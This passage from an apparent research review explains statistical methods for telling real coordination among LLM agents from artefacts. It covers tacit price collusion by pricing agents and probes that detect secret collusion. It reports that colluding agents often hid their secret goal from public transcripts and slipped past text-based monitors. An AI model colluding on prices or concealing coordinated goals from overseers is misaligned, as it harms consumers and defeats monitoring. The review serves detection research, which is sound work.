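Debate beat the vote by 17 points, but this doesn't by itself show that agents shared clues successfully, because they did even better when they read messages about other questions, though this used 48% more tokens. Most agents started with the wrong answer. When all four others gave the same wrong answer, an agent dropped it 4% of the time in a real debate and 63% of the time when it read irrelevant messages. The irrelevant messages seem to have helped by breaking agreement on a wrong answer.

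Communication can help even after accounting for token use. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. Teams of five with a shared folder solved 8.0% of games, compared with 2.2% for the best of five separate agents. Matching the teams would take about 33 separate agents and 4.9 times as many tokens.

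Teams solved one of the games in 13 of 20 trials (65%), although none of 64 separate agents had solved it. More attempts alone can't explain the teams' result. Even if a single agent's true success rate were 4.6%, about the highest rate plausibly consistent with 64 failures, at least one of five separate agents would solve the game only 21% of the time.

Separate agents did better than teams on small budgets. Teams of two had no advantage over two separate agents on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks in which agents may not have been able to tell reliably which partial solution was better. Park and colleagues also told the teams to try different approaches, an instruction the separate agents apparently didn't get. Giving agents the same instructions but private folders would show how much of the teams' gain came from reading one another's work.

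Overall scores can also hide whether agents coordinate. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) scored ordinary tasks in a survival game separately from tasks that require coordination. On the hardest setting, GPT-5.4 earned 11.8% of the available reward for ordinary tasks but 4.2% for coordination, while Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 13.8% and 17.5%. Communication made the largest difference to the coordination score.

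### When matching prices suggest agreement

In Anthropic's pricing game, three to eight agents sell goods that cost each of them 10, and each tries to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. The runs without direct communication, in which agents matched prices through the public board, are harder to interpret because competing sellers also match prices, since customers would avoid a more expensive one.

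The relevant benchmark is the *Nash equilibrium* of a single round, a set of prices at which no seller could earn more by changing only its own price. If the goods are identical and everyone buys the cheapest, a seller can undercut any price well above 10 by a penny and take all the customers, so the equilibrium price is 10 or just above it. Agents that all charge 10.01 are competing even though their prices match, unlike agents that all charge 15. Anthropic doesn't give the selling prices, so the matching alone doesn't show that the agents colluded.

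Competitive prices can be much higher than cost if customers have preferences between sellers. For a market with two similar sellers, *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) calculates the equilibrium price from

x = c + μ / (1 − s),

where c is the cost, s is the share of potential customers who buy from each seller, and μ is larger when customers care less about price. With c = 1 and μ = 0.25, the solution is x ≈ 1.47, at which s is about 0.47. A price 47% above cost is therefore fully competitive in this market, and an analyst who used cost as the benchmark would get a false positive.

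*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) counts pricing as collusion only if prices converge and exceed the Nash level. Two agents that valued future profits kept prices 22% above that level, and four such agents kept them 11% above. Agents that valued only present profits priced competitively.

Prices above the Nash level could still come from a shared prior, since copies of one model might all add the same markup regardless of what their rivals do. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) tried to rule out a related explanation, that agents fail to find the equilibrium. In its game, sellers choose how much to produce. When the researchers made every seller choose the most profitable response to the others, the market came within 1% of the equilibrium in six rounds or fewer. The paper cites this result as support for intentional tacit collusion, but the result shows only that a simple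 rule finds the equilibrium quickly, not that the agents had identified the equilibrium and avoided it.

The agents' set-up also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), some agents kept prices high even for identical goods. Others, which worked from summaries of past rounds and assigned probabilities to a range of prices, moved towards the Nash level when they played copies of themselves.

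A researcher can apply the same controls to the public board to separate a shared markup from a response to rivals. They could show each agent prices from another market or lower one seller's price by hand. If the other agents' prices don't change, their markup is probably a shared default. If the agents respond to one another and still price above the Nash level, that fits tacit collusion, which *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) defines as collusion through public information alone. Running the same market with and without the private channel would show how much explicit agreement raises prices.

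## How many independent observations there are, and how many positive results are true

If 1,000 copies of one model all raise their prices in the same hour, an analyst may have 1,000 independent observations or little more than one, and the p-value depends on which. Even a correct p-value doesn't give the probability that the agents coordinated, which also depends on how common coordination is and how often the test detects it.

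### Effective sample size

Suppose that n observations have the same variance and that any two of them have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is then 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be if they were independent. Dividing n by this factor, called the *design effect*, gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 1,000 agents with r = 0.3, n_eff is 1,000 / 300.7, or about 3.3. Adding more agents would hardly help, because n_eff can never exceed 1/r. A 600 to 400 split between two options is more than six standard errors from an even split if the agents are independent, but only about a third of a standard error if r is 0.3. Even a correlation of 0.01 reduces n_eff from 1,000 to 91.

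Measured correlations are often much higher than that. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The number of independent forecasters they were worth stayed between 1.4 and 1.5 as the number of copies rose from 5 to 40. Between four different models, the correlation was 0.40, at which ten agents are worth about 2.2 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found almost the same correlation, 0.39, among nine judges from seven model families. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

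Begin and Kohli both estimated r by recording whether each agent was right or wrong on the same list of questions, then averaging the correlations over all pairs of agents. The formula assumes that every pair is about equally correlated. Kohli therefore also used a method that doesn't need this assumption, dividing the number of judges by the largest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix, and got 2.16 instead of 2.18.

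Another method compares variances. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models voted on each software package. The number of "yes" votes had a variance of 1.17, compared with 0.378 for independent votes, a ratio of 3.1. This ratio equals 1 + 4r, where r is the average correlation between two models' votes, so r ≈ 0.52. The five votes were therefore equivalent to 5 / 3.1 ≈ 1.6 independent votes.

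Independent agents can agree by chance, so raw agreement is not a correlation. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) estimates r for a team of N agents as (NA − 1)/(N − 1), where A is the probability that two of them give the same answer. If ten agents each toss a fair coin, any two agree half the time, so the formula gives a correlation of 0.44 even though the agents are independent. The analyst should subtract the agreement expected by chance, as κ does, before estimating r.

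The correlation also depends on what varies between runs. One model's repeated answers to the same question are nearly independent, as with the Fermi questions, but across different questions its copies tend to fail on the same ones. A thousand runs of one prompt therefore give a thousand observations of how that model answers it, but only one of how language models in general do.

### The run, the platform or the model

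The unit of analysis should match what the claim generalises over. If the claim is that a channel changes how a certain model's agents behave, the unit is the run, because agents in one run can affect one another. If the claim is about social networks of agents, the unit is the platform, so Moltbook is one observation however many agents it has. A claim about language models in general needs many models, and even those are not fully independent.

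In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) treated each run as one observation. In their main experiment, eight copies of a Qwen model discussed a budget for 30 rounds and took a short personality test before and after. Their answers changed more than those of copies given the same instructions but no discussion. With eight runs of one kind and five of the other, there are 1,287 ways to assign the labels. In one of the two scenarios, answers changed more in every discussion run than in any run without discussion, which gives p = 1/1,287, or about 0.0008.

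This result doesn't by itself show that the agents became dependent, since isolated agents could all change too. Copies that wrote privately for 30 rounds showed about three-quarters of the extra change. The correlation between agents in the same run measures dependence directly, and it ranged from −0.08 to 0.13. At 0.13, eight agents count as about 4.2 independent ones. These estimates are rough because there were so few runs. A low estimate from eight runs can't rule out that agents who talked influenced one another, so it is still safer to treat the run as the unit.

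### Striking examples

Holtz's data contain 115,031 Moltbook comments. If something has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in each comment, we would expect it about 11.5 times, and it is almost certain to appear at least once. So when someone searches for eerie comments and posts the best one, the size of the site is enough to explain the find.

Several of the best-known examples from Moltbook were fake or linked to human marketers. Harlan Stewart, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked into the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. Two were linked to human accounts that marketed AI messaging apps, and the third showed a post that didn't exist, according to Live Science's *What is Moltbook?*. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, shared a post calling for spaces where humans couldn't watch. MIT Technology Review later found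 that a human pretending to be a bot had written it, as Business Today (2026) reports. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* describes other fakes, including one in which an agent seemed to publish its owner's credit card details.

The three viral posts that were checked were all fake, but that doesn't show that most posts on Moltbook were fake either. Suppose one post in 1,000 is fake, but a fake is 5,000 times as likely as a real post to go viral because its author designed it to shock. Then 83% of viral posts are fake.

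A random sample avoids both mistakes:

1. List every comment once, by its ID.
2. Write down what will count as an example before reading any.
3. Draw, say, 300 comments with a recorded random seed.
4. Have two people classify them without seeing the votes or the authors' names.
5. Report the share that qualify, with its margin of error, and quote only from the sample.

For a claim about agents, the analyst should sample agents first and then one comment from each. Otherwise, the four accounts that wrote about a third of the comments in Li's data could dominate the sample. For a claim about coordination, sampling whole threads makes more sense, because a single comment rarely shows that one agent's action depended on another's.

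A random sample is poor at finding rare events. If none of the 300 sampled comments qualifies, the true share could still be as high as 1%, or about 1,150 comments. The analyst can also search for likely cases, but should then sample the comments the search did not return.

### How many positive results are true

Suppose an analyst tests 1,000 groups of agents, 10 of which really coordinate. The test has 80% *power*, meaning it detects 80% of real cases, and a false-positive rate of 5%. On average, it detects 8 of the 10 real cases and produces 49.5 false positives among the other 990 groups. Only about 14% of the positive results (8 / 57.5) are true, although every one has a p-value below 5%.

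If π is the share of groups that coordinate, the share of positives that are true is

π × power / [π × power + (1 − π) × false-positive rate].

The table shows several ways to improve it. The stricter thresholds assume a one-sided test with a normally distributed statistic.

| Procedure | True positives | False positives | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test at 5% | 8 | 49.5 | 14% |
| One test at 1% | 5.6 | 9.9 | 36% |
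| One test at 0.1% | 2.7 | 1.0 | 73% |
| Two independent tests, both significant at 5% | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% |
| One test at 5%, but 200 of the 1,000 groups coordinate | 160 | 40 | 80% |

The strictest threshold misses seven of the ten real cases. Adding a second test gives about the same share of true results among the positives and misses fewer than four real cases, but only if its false alarms are independent of the first test's. A shared template that set off the first test may also set off the second. If half of the first test's false alarms recur in the second, only 21% of positives are true.

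These figures also assume that the false-positive rate is really 5%. In the simulations by Hart and colleagues, a hidden grouping raised it to 13.3%. At that rate there would be 132 false alarms, and only 6% of the positives would be true.

In the last row, the prior (the probability of coordination before the test) is higher. Analysts can raise it by testing only groups they have another reason to suspect, such as agents with a joint task and a working channel. The prior should probably be low for agents that merely post on the same site. *Mind Viruses* (2026) searched 700,000 Moltbook posts for ideas that spread by telling readers to pass them on. Several clusters looked like successful spread, but in each cluster one or a few agents had written most of the posts, and new posts stopped soon after those agents stopped posting. The search could find only explicit wording, so it doesn't give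 a base rate for subtler coordination.

A test can also correctly detect unusual activity but identify the wrong accounts. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) studied 26 known influence operations on social media, using networks of accounts that acted on the same items close together in time. Under the paper's theory, the signal in 51 networks was too weak for any test to detect reliably when the null model kept each account's daily rhythm. A search still found a significantly dense group in 47 of these, but the group matched the real operation better than chance in only 15.

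### Trying many statistics

An analyst who tries 20 unrelated statistics on data that contain no coordination has a 64% chance of getting at least one p-value below 5%. Holm's correction is strict because it limits the chance of even one false positive. When a few false positives are acceptable, the analyst can instead control the *false-discovery rate*, the expected share of reported findings that are false.

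The usual way to control the false discovery rate is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. To keep the rate at 5% with m tests, the analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05/m. That result and all those before it count as findings. Suppose ten statistics give p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.019, 0.03 and five above 0.2. The first five limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so the first four results count. Under Holm's correction, only the first would count. Both methods need the p-values of every statistic the analyst tried, including the nonsignificant ones.

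Zheng and colleagues tested five more models in two scenarios, and five of the ten comparisons were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce an average of 0.5 significant results. But each comparison had only three runs per condition, and a two-sided exact test on six runs can't give a p-value below 10%. The five results must therefore come from another test, possibly one that counted agents instead of runs as independent observations, so the expected number of false positives may be well above 0.5.

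An analyst who holds out part of the data can try any number of statistics on the rest, choose one, and test it once on the held-out part. The split should follow the unit of analysis. If an analyst splits Moltbook's comments at random, copies of the same template will land in both parts, and a pattern caused by the template will seem to replicate. Splitting by run, or by week with the busiest accounts removed, is safer.

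Analysts can also commit to the statistic, null model, exclusions and threshold before they see the results, as the two labs in the shared-store experiment did by exchanging hashes.

### What a combined p-value means

When no single group gives clear evidence, analysts sometimes combine the groups' p-values with Fisher's method. A small combined p-value is evidence against the hypothesis that the null model holds in *every* group, but analysts can't tell from it how many groups depart from the null model, or which ones.

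A single group can make the combined p-value low. If nine groups have a p-value of 0.5 and a tenth has one in a million, the combined p-value is about 0.5%. Many slightly low p-values can also produce a low combined p-value, as may have happened with the 600 groups in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*. A claim that agents "typically" coordinate therefore needs an estimate of the effect in each group and of how much it varies between groups. The groups must also be independent, so ten chat rooms that received the same news item don't qualify.

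### Planting a known signal

A test that finds nothing may have been unable to find anything. The analyst can check this by planting coordination in the data:

1. Take data without the claimed effect, such as merged logs of isolated runs.
2. Alter the records of a few agents so that they coordinate in a known way, for example by making them copy one another's format 20% of the time.
3. Run the whole analysis, including every filter.
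4. Repeat this several hundred times and record how often the test detects the planted group.
5. Do the same with weaker and stronger signals, and with none.

*Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) did something similar for defences against attacks on agents. For one Llama model, its randomisation test detected a planted effect of one percentage point 10% of the time, two points 28%, three points 65% and five points every time. If that test finds nothing, a five-point effect is very unlikely, but a two-point effect is still quite possible.

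*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) planted campaigns written by a language model among up to 195 real Telegram channels. It measures detection by AUC, the probability that a random campaign channel scores higher than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Searching for identical text worked perfectly on copied posts, but its AUC fell to between 0.36 and 0.53 when each channel paraphrased. The AUC of a test for synchronised posting fell from at least 0.95 to about 0.5 when the campaign spread its posts over six hours. Comparing meanings with embeddings found every campaign whose channels each pushed the message four times a day.

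Quiet campaigns were much harder to find. When ten channels each posted a vague message once a day in their own style, the embedding test still had an AUC of 0.87. But a threshold that caught eight of the ten also flagged 16.6% of the 195 ordinary channels. That is about 32 false alarms, so only 20% of the flagged channels belonged to the campaign.

The same tests failed almost completely when language-model agents also wrote the ordinary posts. The embedding test's AUC was about 0.6 even for a campaign that it had detected perfectly among real channels. The typical simulated channel's similarity score was about 40 times that of the typical real one, so the ordinary channels looked coordinated too. The campaign channels also published more unrelated posts in this setting, which explains some of the drop. A detector validated on human accounts may therefore be of little use on a site like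 Moltbook, and analysts should insert their test signals among agents' posts.

### Benchmarks for groups of agents

In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) present NARCBench, which plants secret collusion in small groups of agents, such as committees. They trained *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on the committees. These probes separated colluding from honest groups almost perfectly in a card game with hidden signals.

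Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, point out that every colluder in the benchmark had been told to collude and no honest agent had. They added agents that received the same instruction and refused. The published type of probe could not tell these refusers from colluders (AUC 0.46). A probe trained with refusers as examples could, but its AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.61 when Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction from the agents' context, so it had mostly detected the instruction itself.

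They then let agents with identical prompts choose whether to collude. A probe trained on these choices reached 0.73 without the instruction, so the activity contains some information about the decision. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the probe caught 45% of attempts. If 10 groups in 1,000 colluded, it would produce 4.5 true positives and 9.9 false positives, so about 31% of its alarms would be true.

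Reading the public discussion worked far worse. At the same false-alarm rate, the best text-based method caught only 5% of attempts. In 57% of attempts, no colluder publicly argued for the group's secret goal before the vote. Finding nothing suspicious in the public transcript is therefore almost no evidence that the agents were honest.

### What a null result is worth

Some groups are too small or too subtle for any method. Iannucci and colleagues give each pair of accounts a score of −ln p − 1, which averages zero for independent pairs, and call the average score within the coordinating group μ. For a small group of k accounts among n, no test is reliable if μ is below about

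√[2 ln(n/k) / (k − 1)].

For 20 accounts among 10,000, this limit is 0.81. The fast tests they analyse need a μ of about √n / (k − 1), or 5.3. At that μ, half of the coordinating pairs in their model have p-values below about 1.3%. Between the two limits, a search through every possible group of 20 might succeed, but no computer could finish it. These figures are approximations that assume a large population, a single coordinating group and independent pairs.

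Small samples can make a test just as weak. *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?* compared ways for agents to recover from earlier failures and found no significant differences. In one comparison, the two methods' results differed on only eight tasks. A two-sided sign test on eight tasks is significant only if the same method wins all of them, and a method that truly wins 75% of such tasks would do that only 10% of the time. The study rightly reports that it detected no effect at the available power, not that there is no effect.

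Poor measurement can hide coordination too. Murtuza first searched the agents' wiki for general words such as "message" and "reply", and found communication in 33 of 13,692 edits. Murtuza then read a sample of the raw text and saw that the agents used words such as "relay" and "cohort". A search using the agents' own vocabulary found 4,320 edits.

A null result is stronger evidence against coordination when the test has more power. Suppose the probability of coordination was 50% before the test, and the test has a false-positive rate of 5%. A null result lowers that probability to 17% if the test has 80% power, but only to 49% if it has 10% power.
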